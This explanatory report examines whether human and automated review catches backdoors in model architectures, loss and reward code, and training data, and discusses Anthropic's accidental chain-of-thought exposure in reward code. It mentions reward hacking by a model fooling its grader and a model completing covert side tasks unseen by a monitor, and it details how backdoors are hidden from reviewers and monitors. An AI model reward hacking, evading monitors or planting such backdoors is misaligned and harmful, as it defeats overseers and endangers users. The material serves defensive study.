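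Response times can also reveal information. Many services store their calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins with the same words, so a quick response suggests that someone has recently sent the same opening. In *Isonomy* (2026), an attacker with access to the victim's account identified the victim's prompt among eight candidates in 28% of trials, compared with 12.5% by chance. Separating the stored calculations by account did not help in that case. *Isonomy* proposes a system that hides the time saved, and one version kept 98.4% of the unprotected system's throughput in one test.

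Tracking which user owns which data while the service runs catches some leaks that analyzing the model's graph misses. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed the need for this in *Here is a GIFT*, where they took control of vLLM through a known vulnerability and made it use one user's stored data for everyone's requests. A user who introduced himself as Bob then received a greeting addressed to Alice, although the model's own operations were unchanged.

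A system called GIFT encrypts each user's data with a separate key and decrypts it only for processing on the graphics chips. A small trusted program records who owns each part of the chips' memory. Before every operation, the program checks whether the result would mix two users' data and blocks the operation if it would. GIFT reduced throughput by about 4% in its basic version, and by up to 10.7% in a version that also protects the data from the cloud provider. It does not prevent timing leaks, and developers still have to write part of the rules by hand for each new kind of operation.

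## Can reviewers spot a backdoor written into a model's architecture?

An architectural backdoor is in the code that defines a model's layers. Reviewers missed it most of the time in two experiments, even though code review should work well against a backdoor that is visible in the file. Most backdoors in the research literature are in a model's weights, which a reviewer cannot read.

### How a design can contain a backdoor

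Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of backdoor in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. The backdoor consists of a trigger detector and a path that carries the detector's output to a later layer. The detector is made of fixed operations without weights, and it returns roughly zero for ordinary inputs and a large number for inputs that contain the trigger. When the large number reaches the later layer, it changes the model's answer.

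In the experiments, the trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard in the corner of an image. The detector computes one number that is large near bright pixels and another that is large near dark pixels, then multiplies them. The product is large only where bright and dark pixels are close together. The altered model adds this product to the values in a later layer, where it outweighs the features the model has computed from the image. The detector has to read the original image because the layers' weights aren't set until training, so nobody can predict what a checkerboard will look like after passing through several layers.

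The bank's fraud detector could contain a simpler version. Suppose the model computes a raw score *s* for each payment and converts it into a probability, so that a raw score of 4 means a 98% chance of fraud. Extra code computes *d*, which is 1 if the amount is exactly 4,137.29 euros and 0 otherwise. The model then uses this as its raw score:

*s* × (1 − *d*)

For ordinary payments, *d* is 0, so the score stays the same. For a payment of 4,137.29 euros, the score becomes 0, which means a 50% chance of fraud. If the bank blocks only payments with a fraud chance above 90%, this one goes through.

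Training cannot remove the backdoor, because *d* does not depend on any weight. For a payment with the trigger, the formula multiplies every slope the optimiser uses by 1 − *d*, which is 0, so the model learns nothing from a fraudulent payment of 4,137.29 euros even if the training data include one. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar construction to show that a backdoor can survive any amount of retraining.

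Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested whether backdoors in an image classifier survive retraining. They inserted backdoors in three ways: poisoning the training data, editing the weights and altering the architecture. They then discarded the weights and trained the model from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. The first two backdoors disappeared, but the architectural one still reduced the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing whenever the checkerboard trigger was present. In one example, the trigger made the model identify every face as Will Smith.

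Two weaknesses could reveal this early design. It slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and it could only make the model fail, not produce an answer the attacker chose. The conference version, *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023), adds a variant that produced the chosen answer every time, even after retraining. But this variant needs an output layer that treats one answer differently from the rest, which is much easier to see.

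Langford and colleagues removed most of these weaknesses. They built detectors for arbitrary triggers out of common operations and described 12 types of architectural backdoor. Ten of the 12 needed 6 to 22 extra lines of code, and 11 slowed the model by 8% or less. When the researchers trained models with and without a backdoor from the same random seed, the weights were bit-for-bit identical, so neither testing accuracy nor inspecting the weights could reveal the backdoor. Until someone uses the trigger, the evidence is in the code and the computation graph.

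### Two minutes per model

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether people notice such code, in work later published by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2025). According to the preprint, the 11 participants were five undergraduates, five doctoral students and one graduate, all from one university's computer science department.

In the first part, participants looked at pairs of model definitions for a minute each and said which they preferred. They did not know that some contained backdoors. In the six pairs with a backdoored model, they chose it 12 times out of 36, or 33%. Each pair also contained two different architectures, such as AlexNet and the newer ResNet, so this result does not show that people tend to avoid backdoors. Participants mostly gave simplicity, coding style and familiarity as their reasons. They rarely mentioned the backdoor code, and dismissed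 it when they did.

In the second part, the researchers explained what architectural backdoors do and warned that the models might contain them. Participants then had two minutes to point out anything suspicious in each model. They identified the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews, or 37%, but were not confident in about half of those cases.

| Backdoored model | Reviews | Reviews that identified the backdoor |
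|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |

Two models account for eight of the 11 successes, so the average depends heavily on which backdoors the researchers chose. The GoogLeNet backdoor read the model's own output instead of the image, so a reviewer who followed the image through the code would not have come across it. In SwinTransformer, some variable names looked like `x` but were Cyrillic or Coptic letters. The code editor displayed them slightly differently and warned about unusual characters, but only one of six reviewers identified the backdoor.

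The 37% is a share of reviews, not of people. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), attributes the figure to professional reviewers, but at least ten of the original study's 11 participants were students.

Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 reviews of clean models. They most often suspected standard code that downloads trained weights from a web link, and next most often code that rescales images using fixed numbers. The first suspicion was still reasonable, since whoever controls the link could supply backdoored weights.

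### Language models on the same code

In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored models and two clean ones to two free chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. When asked if anything looked suspicious, Bard identified three of the six backdoors and gave useful hints about the other three. It identified only two when the prompt included a definition and an example of an architectural backdoor. GPT-3.5 identified one backdoor across the three prompts the researchers tried.

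The preprint's summary says that language models in general outperformed people, but only Bard did. Bard also named four or five harmless components in each clean model when the question was open-ended. Both systems are long out of date, so these results are a poor guide to current models. Newer models still failed to recognise the purpose of the data-stealing code that Li and colleagues gave them.

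### A second experiment, with larger models

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the human experiment with models that process both images and text, in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. Their backdoor changes the values that one layer passes to the next:

new values = old values + *T* × *v*

*T* is about 1 if the user's text contains the trigger and about 0 otherwise. The steering vector *v* is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards some behaviour. To make a model refuse requests, for example, the researchers set *v* to the average difference between the model's internal values for requests it refuses and those for requests it answers.

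One version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, backdoored with the word "image" as the trigger, refused nearly all of about 26,000 legitimate questions. Its accuracy did not change when the trigger was absent. Another version classified harmful pictures as harmless.

The researchers avoided an `if` statement that checks for the trigger, since a reviewer might recognise it. Their code instead subtracts numbers to compare them and feeds the result into a sigmoid, a smooth curve that is common in neural networks. The steering vector is in the model file, among numbers that training leaves unchanged. A reviewer can therefore see that the code adds something but not what effect it will have. Retraining from scratch would probably stop this particular attack, because the new model would represent refusal differently and the old vector would no longer match.

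A company could receive such code with a downloaded model. The only sign in the company's own code might be the setting `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets a popular library run the supplier's model code. Microsoft and Salesforce publish models that need this setting, so it does not indicate an attack, but it does mean the reviewer has more code to read.

The 14 participants were ten doctoral students, a master's student and three people from industry. Each received four files: clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-VL and of BLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The backdoor made up 1–1.5% of its file and imitated the style of the surrounding code.

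| | Qwen3-VL | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the backdoored version, before any warning | 8 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Raised a security concern, before any warning | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Identified the backdoor, after a warning | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Participants had 15 minutes to compare the files and choose the versions they preferred. They based their choices on things like the imports, the coding style and how modular the code seemed, and some liked what appeared to be extra features. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. Several participants marked harmless code as suspicious.

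These preferences are more informative than the earlier study's because each pair contained two versions of the same model. Most participants chose the backdoored version, but there were too few participants to show that backdoors make code more attractive.

### How far the results apply to real reviews

Both teams warn that their samples are too small for statistical conclusions. Langford and colleagues call their results anecdotal, and Briglia and colleagues call theirs qualitative evidence. The 14 people were not a random sample of practitioners, but even if they had been, one success among them would be compatible with a true detection rate from below 1% to about 34%.

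The conditions also bias the results in opposite directions. Participants had two minutes per model in the first study, and in the second they had only five minutes for all four files once they knew what to look for. Professional reviewers with a few hours would probably find more. But the researchers had already picked out the right files. In practice, a reviewer would first have to find the suspicious file among a model's other code and the libraries it uses, usually without any warning. Neither study measured how large these effects are.

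Participants also read complete files, as someone would after downloading a model. A colleague reviewing a change at the bank would instead see the new lines marked. A 20-line addition to the fraud detector would be hard to overlook, though the colleague would still have to work out what it does.

An automatic file comparison gives some of the same help when a trusted original exists. In the second study, it would have listed every difference between the clean and backdoored files. The participants' comments about imports and coding style suggest that some of those differences were harmless, so reviewers might have had to separate them from the suspicious ones.

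### What a reviewer could look for

Reviewers in both experiments relied on how familiar and readable the code was, and an attacker can imitate both. The backdoor's structure is harder to disguise, because the backdoor still has to recognise a trigger and affect the model's output.

The best sign of a backdoor in the architecture is probably data taking an unusual route through the model. Langford and colleagues point out that an attacker who does not know the final weights can recognise a trigger only where the data still have a predictable meaning. That usually limits the backdoor's trigger detector to the original input, the final output, or values from layers whose weights are fixed in advance. A reviewer can trace these and question any use of them outside the normal route through the trained layers.

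In a simplified listing of the Qwen3-VL backdoor, for example, a layer in the middle of the model receives the numbers that stand for the words in the prompt. A language model normally uses these numbers at the start to convert the words into internal values. A reviewer could ask why a later layer needs them again.

Some unusual paths are legitimate. Many image models have skip connections, which carry data past one or more layers to make training easier. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from input to output, but that could exclude useful designs. A path is more suspicious if it contains only operations without weights, because these keep working however the model's weights change. Langford and colleagues propose banning long sequences of such operations, with exceptions for known sequences such as Mish, a standard function built from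 several simpler steps.

Unexplained constants are a weaker sign, because model code is full of them. A common version of MobileNetV3, a compact image model, contains a harmless table with 15 rows of six numbers that set the sizes and types of layers. A number that the code compares with the input deserves more attention, as does a stored list that training never changes. The code's author should be able to explain where either came from, but nobody could give a good reason for the 4,137.29 in the bank's model.

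A reviewer can also look for code that reacts to one particular input, even without an `if` statement. Steep curves, high powers and functions that return only the sign of a number can turn a range of values into something close to yes or no. Searching for a list of forbidden functions would not work, because Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build a single logic gate from four common operations, and a detector can combine many gates. Code that singles out one of the model's possible answers also warrants questions.

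A reviewer who suspects a component can ask the author to remove it and run the model on ordinary data. If the component is a good trigger detector, the results will stay the same, because it doesn't affect the model's output on such data. Unchanged results would not prove that the component is malicious, but the author would then need to explain what it is for.

### Inspecting the computation graph

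Some backdoors are easier to see in a diagram of the computation graph, where a separate path from the input stands out. According to Langford and colleagues, the visualization tool torchviz draws only components with weights, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors. Another tool, Netron, can show the fixed operations too. Langford and colleagues recommend checking the graph after the compiler has rearranged it, although it is then harder to read. Large graphs can also contain harmless structures that look suspicious, such as a part of the object-detection model YOLOv5 that resembles a backdoor.

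Software can do some of the searching. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest calculating the range of values each component can produce, because a component whose output always stays within the same limits might be a trigger detector. Childress and colleagues recommend comparing the graph with a trusted record of the intended architecture. The comparison is quick and finds obvious additions, but it can miss backdoors spread over many layers, and it only works if someone has kept the record. The Batch Isolation Checker would not help with the bank example, because a backdoor that changes only the attacker's own result doesn't mix data between users.

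Commercial scanners already search public models for suspicious structures. In their survey, Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, examined 4.47 million model versions and raised about 352,000 alerts in 51,700 models. These totals cover every kind of problem, not only architectural backdoors. One alert concerned SoccerTwos, a public model, but no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the structures the scanner flagged. In one passage, the survey calls some of these structures confirmed backdoors, which goes further than that evidence allows.

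Attackers can also disguise the graph. *ShadowLogic* describes a backdoor in a language model's graph that removes the model's safeguards when a prompt begins with a secret phrase. Its designers obscured the logic that recognises the phrase to make it harder to detect.

A company can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Langford and colleagues added a trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer alters the input slightly, so the trigger no longer reaches the detector as the attacker planned. This disrupted the backdoors in their tests with little loss of accuracy. The backdoor is still in the model, though, and some other input might activate it.

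### Watching the model while it runs

Because reviewers did so badly, Briglia and colleagues built a monitor that looks for a backdoor's effects instead of its code. As a model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Neighbouring layers usually produce similar hidden states, but a steering vector disturbs this pattern.

The monitor measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Suppose one layer produces (10, 0) and the next normally produces (10, 1), giving a cosine of 0.995. If a backdoor adds (0, 10), the second list becomes (10, 11) and the cosine falls to 0.67. The monitor calculates the cosine for every pair of neighbouring layers. It learns the usual pattern from clean examples and raises an alarm when the cosines for a new question depart too far from it, so the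 defender does not need to know the trigger.

| Model | Triggered inputs detected | False alarms on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% |
| BLIP | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |

After an alarm, the system looks for the word that contributed most to it. For Qwen3-VL, that word was the trigger in 499 of 500 cases, and removing it stopped the alarm in 491. For BLIP, where the trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks like an "o", the system picked the right word 94% of the time. An investigator could use the word to test the model and then look for the code that responds to it.

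False alarms would burden a busy service. At the lower rate, 100,000 ordinary questions a day would produce about 2,600 of them. The monitor also cannot detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, so it cannot show before launch that a model is clean.

Briglia and colleagues tested the monitor only on their own kind of backdoor, which adds its whole steering vector at one layer. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the monitor could spread the change over several layers, so that no single step looked unusual.

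## Can reviewers catch faults in the code that scores a model during training?

A backdoor in the architecture stays in the finished model's code, where someone may still find it. Loss and reward code runs only during training, and its effects remain in the weights, which people can't read the way they read code. If reviewers miss a fault in this code before the run starts, someone has to notice it later from the model's behavior.

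### Training follows the score

The optimiser lowers the number that the loss function returns even if the formula is wrong, because it has no other information about what the developers want.

The engineer at the bank wanted to multiply the loss on fraudulent payments by ten. Suppose that 10% of the payments of a certain kind are fraudulent. With the ordinary loss, the detector does best by giving each of them a 10% probability of fraud. If the loss on frauds counts *k* times as much and the true fraud rate is *q*, the best answer becomes

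*p* = *kq* ÷ (*kq* + 1 − *q*)

With *k* = 10 and *q* = 0.1, *p* is 1 ÷ 1.9, or 53%, so the detector flags payments much more readily, as she intended. If she confuses the two labels and multiplies the loss on honest payments instead, *k* is effectively 0.1 and *p* falls to 1.1%, so the detector misses more fraud than before. The program still runs without errors, and the detector's overall accuracy may look excellent, because if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a detector that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time.

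Reward functions are harder to judge than the swapped labels, which at least contradict the description of the change. Reward functions score whole answers or sequences of actions, and a model can often raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the language model Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that a second model, the grader, accepts it. This can happen even when nothing in the grader's code looks wrong.

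Anthropic checks its training environments (tasks and the code that scores them) before training on them. It looks for rewards a model could hack and instructions that don't match the reward. It found many faults in time to fix them but missed others, and it has not measured what share it catches.

### A second task hidden in the loss

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) showed in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that someone who can change only the loss code can plant a backdoor. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attack leaves the architecture, the optimiser and the stored data unchanged.

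For each batch, the altered code first computes the ordinary loss. It then makes copies of the examples, adds the trigger to them, gives them the labels the saboteur wants, and computes the model's loss on those too. It returns a weighted sum:

total loss = α₀ × (loss on the real task) + α₁ × (loss on the hidden task) + α₂ × (loss for evading detection)

The last term is optional. Suppose the bank's detector has a loss of 0.20 on real payments and 2.30 on the hidden task, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The total is 0.14 + 0.69 = 0.83. The optimiser receives only the 0.83, and the best way to lower it is to learn both tasks. The false examples exist only in memory while the program runs, so someone who searched the bank's data for poisoned records would find none.

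| Real task | Trigger | Hidden task | Accuracy on the real task, before and after | Accuracy on the hidden task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | Nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
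| Count the faces in a photo | One pixel | Identify four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judge film reviews | A director's name | Answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

Altered loss code can threaten confidentiality as well as integrity. For example, a company might install the face-counting model to measure how busy a building is, without knowing that it can also recognise particular people. In the film-review experiment, the trigger was the name Ed Wood, which appears in some genuine reviews. Any review that mentions him activates the backdoor, so the saboteur doesn't have to do anything after training.

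### Why the usual tests pass

Accuracy tests seldom include a backdoor's trigger. Only a few of the 5,000 test reviews mentioned Ed Wood, so wrong answers on those hardly affected overall accuracy.

Tests of the code itself were no more useful. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three of the most popular PyTorch projects of the time and found that the tests checked only how many numbers the loss function returned, not their values. They added a backdoor to a copy of one of these projects, Hugging Face's Transformers library, and the modified code passed all the library's unit tests.

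Developers could check the loss values against a small example worked out by hand. If the detector gives a fraudulent payment a 0.9 probability of being fraud, the loss should be 0.11. But the alteration can be written to add the hidden task only after the loss falls below a threshold. A quick test, or the short trial run whose plot the reviewer at the bank might see, could end before the hidden task is added.

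The optional third term trains the model to pass particular inspections. The researchers used it to defeat a tool that searches for small triggers and another that checks which part of an image determines the answer. Evasion lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. They also tested a defence that clips gradients and adds noise, as in differentially private training. This can suppress a few poisoned examples, because each has little influence, but the altered loss code added the hidden task to every batch. All these defences date from 2020 or earlier, so the results don't show how well newer ones would work.

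Training becomes slower and needs more memory, since the program has to run the model on the extra examples. A team that trains the same model every week might notice. For a new model or new hardware, nobody knows how much time and memory training should normally take, and the saboteur can reduce the extra work by altering only a tenth of the batches.

### What the altered code looks like

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov believe inspection can uncover this kind of backdoor, and they hoped their work would persuade developers to review changes more carefully. They did not test whether reviewers notice it. In their simplified listing, the altered version adds nine lines to the training loop, plus the functions those lines call.

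A loss function normally takes the model's outputs and the correct labels and returns a number. The altered one does several other things, and a reviewer could ask about each:

- It creates new inputs.
- It assigns new labels to them.
- It runs the model a second time.
- It computes gradients, which the rest of the training program normally does.
- It behaves differently once the loss falls below a certain value.

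Most of these also occur in honest code. Developers often train one model on several tasks and add up the losses, and some methods run the model on distorted copies of its examples to make it more robust. The code uses the gradients to recalculate the weights α₀ and α₁ during training, because the saboteur cannot tune them in advance. The absence of gradients is only weak evidence that the code is safe, because in the experiment with two-digit numbers, fixed equal weights still gave more than 93% accuracy on the hidden tasks and lowered accuracy on the real one by about one percentage point.

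The new labels are probably the best clue, as they were with the synthetic examples that hid private data. In the bank's loss code, a line that changed an amount to 4,137.29 euros and the label to "honest" would be hard to justify. The saboteur could put the two changes in separate helper functions with harmless names, so the reviewer has to read every function the loss code calls.

Reviewers also have to know where the loss code is. Some libraries keep it in separate files, but the Transformers library computed the loss in each model's code, among the layers. A company that required a second approval only for files with "loss" in their names would have missed that loss code.

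### Checking the graph at every step

The defence that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose relies on the computation graph. To calculate a loss on the hidden task, the program has to pass extra examples through the model, and this adds a second branch to the graph. The check works as follows:

1. An expert builds the graph of normal training, including the loss, and inspects it.
2. The developers sign the graph, so that nobody can change it unnoticed, and publish it with the model's code.
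3. At every training step, a program compares the graph of the current loss with the signed one. They must match exactly.

The comparison has to cover every step because a backdoor can succeed even if the code adds it only now and then. Counting the loss functions in the graph is not enough, since the altered code can do the same arithmetic without calling a standard loss function. The researchers built a prototype of the check and knew of no efficient way around it, provided the saboteur controls only the loss code and not the signed graph.

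Review is still needed. Any legitimate change to the formula also changes the graph, so the engineer's multiplication by ten would need a new inspection and signature. The graph also contains only operations, not what the numbers mean, so if she multiplied the loss on the wrong payments, it could look just like the correct one.

In reinforcement learning, the graph usually shows even less, because the reward typically enters the calculation as a finished number from a separate program. The graph is the same whether that program scored the model's answer or other text it should never have received.

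### Reward code that could see the model's reasoning

Anthropic found an error of this second kind in its own training. Its Claude models can write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The chain of thought is useful only if the model has no incentive to censor it. A model that scores lower whenever its reasoning mentions cheating may learn to stop mentioning it but keep cheating. In a December 2025 addition to the Claude Opus 4.5 documentation, Anthropic (2025) said that its continuing practice was not to train on the chain of thought.

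In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, disclosed an exception. Because of a technical error, the reward had depended partly on the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). All of these episodes involved simulated users who asked for long reports on topics related to misuse, and a disproportionate share came late in training.

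The April risk report disclosed a much larger error. Reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts this as at least the second independent incident. A comment on the post quotes a figure of 7.8% for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then revised its estimates in an August 2026 risk report, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new numbers in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

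| Model | Earlier figure | August 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Below 0.01%, for the first error alone | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | 2.7% |

The August figures cover exposed episodes that Anthropic actually trained on, so the two columns may not measure exactly the same thing. Mowshowitz describes the new figures as lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously believed almost all the leaks were gone, but then found more. New controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1%, according to a news report on Webull, a share-trading platform.

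The public description of the April case attributes it to a technical error, but doesn't include the faulty code or indicate whether anyone had reviewed it. The case shows that such faults can reach several models in a row, but not that reviewers examined the faulty code and missed the error.

### What the error did, and what critics suspect

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor, had given some cause for concern. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. By Mowshowitz's account, the August report concluded that the exposure had substantially damaged monitoring of Mythos Preview, although Anthropic saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become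 less faithful.

The evidence from other models is mixed. According to the Opus 4.8 documentation, as quoted in the comments on the Redwood post, the same test showed no significant change, even though far fewer of that model's episodes were affected than Opus 4.7's.

Commenters also disagreed about whether the exposed reasoning could have affected the scores. One argued that for office work the reward depends only on whether the model completes the task, so the reasoning would make no difference. Another replied that a grader might also apply general rules of conduct, or mark a model down for admitting that it took a shortcut. Anthropic supports the second view for at least some episodes. The code that received the reasoning sometimes included preference models, which score text by how much people would like it, and Anthropic accepts that this put some training pressure on the reasoning.

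There are only guesses about the cause. Redwood Research suspects, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building environments in parallel, that each could make the same mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. A commenter suggested that the engineers who run the tests and the safety staff had not been talking to each other. Another asked whether Claude had written the faulty change, and got no answer.

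Another error, which Mowshowitz also quotes from the August report, did show up in the model's behaviour. Anthropic had prepared conversations in which the model appears to have done something wrong and then admits it, and training was supposed to teach only the admission. Developers usually do this by giving text the model should imitate a weight of 1 in the loss and the rest a weight of 0. A bug gave all the model's turns a weight of 1, so the model learned the bad behaviour as well as the admission. When testers started a conversation with harmful text in the model's name, this early version went along with it about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a similar stage. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the faulty data.

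### How many reward inputs to check

Suppose a reward function receives a variable called `response`. The code that assembled the variable, perhaps in another file, determines whether it holds only the model's answer or its reasoning too. Chromium OS reviewers often missed flaws that depended on code elsewhere. Reading the text that the reward function actually received can be easier than tracing the code.

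Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 random reward inputs would probably have revealed the larger error. If a fault affects a share *f* of episodes, the chance that *n* random samples all miss it is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 8% of episodes, a check of 100 sampled episodes has a 0.92¹⁰⁰ chance of missing it, which is about 0.00024, or once in 4,000 tries. If the fault affects 0.01% of episodes, the same check has a 99% chance of missing it.

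| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| 0.27% | 24% | About 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

To be likely to find a leak, a reviewer needs to check a number of reward inputs roughly equal to 3 divided by the share that contain one. A person can read 36 inputs in an afternoon, but not 30,000. If Anthropic meets its target of leaks in less than 0.1% of inputs, checking 100 will usually find nothing, even if some leaks remain.

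This calculation holds only if readers recognise the fault whenever they see an affected sample. If they recognise it half the time, a fault in 8% of samples is as hard to find as one in 4%, and the chance of missing it in 100 samples rises from one in 4,000 to about one in 60. To recognise the fault, readers have to know that reasoning does not belong in the input. Redwood believes that the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, was exposed because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid exposing it. A reviewer at that time might have seen the reasoning and had no grounds to object.

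The samples must also come from the whole run. Someone who checked only the first weeks of training could easily have missed the rarer error in Opus 4.6, which was concentrated towards the end. If a fault affects every episode in an environment, taking one sample from each environment will find it, however small that environment's share of the total. Reviewers can also do this before a large run, when no representative sample of episodes exists yet. One sample per environment may still miss a fault that appears only for certain requests.

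### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood Research also proposes a test that a computer can run on a large number of episodes:

1. Take a finished episode and record its reward.
2. Replace the model's reasoning with different text, leaving the task, the actions and the final answer exactly as they were.
3. Calculate the reward again.
4. If the reward has changed, the reasoning influenced it.

Suppose a model completes a spreadsheet correctly and receives a reward of 0.80. A tester leaves the spreadsheet unchanged but adds to the model's reasoning a sentence about copying the answers from a hidden file. The reward drops to 0.55, so the reward code must have used the reasoning. The tester can detect this leak without reading the code or knowing where the leak is.

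A reward from a fixed formula should not change at all. A language model's scores may vary even for identical text, so when one does the grading, the tester has to score each version several times. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging 25 scores for each version leaves a standard error of about 0.014 on the difference. A drop of 0.25 is then unmistakable, but a drop of 0.01 could easily be chance.

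Chance produces more false alarms when the test covers many episodes. Among 30,000 correct episodes, about 80 would differ by more than three standard errors by chance, while a fault that affects 0.01% of episodes would affect only about three. The tester can retest the suspicious episodes with fresh scores, since chance differences seldom repeat.

The test's result also depends on the replacement text. A grader that lowers the score for an admission of cheating might give the same score to two harmless versions of the reasoning, so the test would pass even though the code had access to all the reasoning. An easier test for exposure would put a random string of characters in the reasoning and search the reward function's input for it. This would work even if the score did not change, but not if another program summarised the reasoning first and dropped the string.

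Such tests could run automatically whenever someone adds or changes an environment. A commenter on the Redwood post called this a solved problem in software development, where teams routinely test the parts of a program together before launch. The post estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable process in a couple of weeks. Both estimates come from outside the company and benefit from hindsight.

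Even reward code that passes both tests can put some pressure on a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 occasionally wrote text resembling its reasoning in its answer, which the reward function has to read. One of Redwood's authors guesses that this affects what Claude models write in their reasoning more than the accidental exposure did. Anthropic also initially trains new models on transcripts from older ones, so habits a model learned from faulty reward code may pass to a successor whose own reward code is correct.

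## What does clean code prove about the weights?

A model can pick up bad habits from an older model even when its own training code is correct, because the code is only one of the things that determine its weights:

final weights = training(code, data, starting weights, random numbers)

Code review covers the first of the four. If the reviewer at the bank finds no fault in the code, he knows how the program will treat the data, starting weights and random numbers it receives. An attacker who controls any of those three can still influence what the detector learns.

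### A few hundred poisoned documents

Suppose a fraudster and some accomplices make several hundred genuine purchases of exactly 4,137.29 euros. The bank correctly labels these payments honest, and the detector may learn from them that the amount is safe. Neither the architecture nor the loss function refers to this amount, whereas an architectural backdoor for it would need code that singles it out.

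Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would become impractical as data sets grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team trained 72 models in total, varying the amount of clean data and using three random seeds for each setting.

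The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it failed with 100. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one token in 620,000. If the other documents were about as long, someone reading at random would have to read nearly 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

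Gibberish is a narrow test, and a user would notice it at once. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They also trained a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned another to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. The study also did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

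Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program the attacker chose. One trigger was a string of rare characters hidden in text that the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some companies' machines.

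| Weights in the model | Success with the file path | Success with the rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

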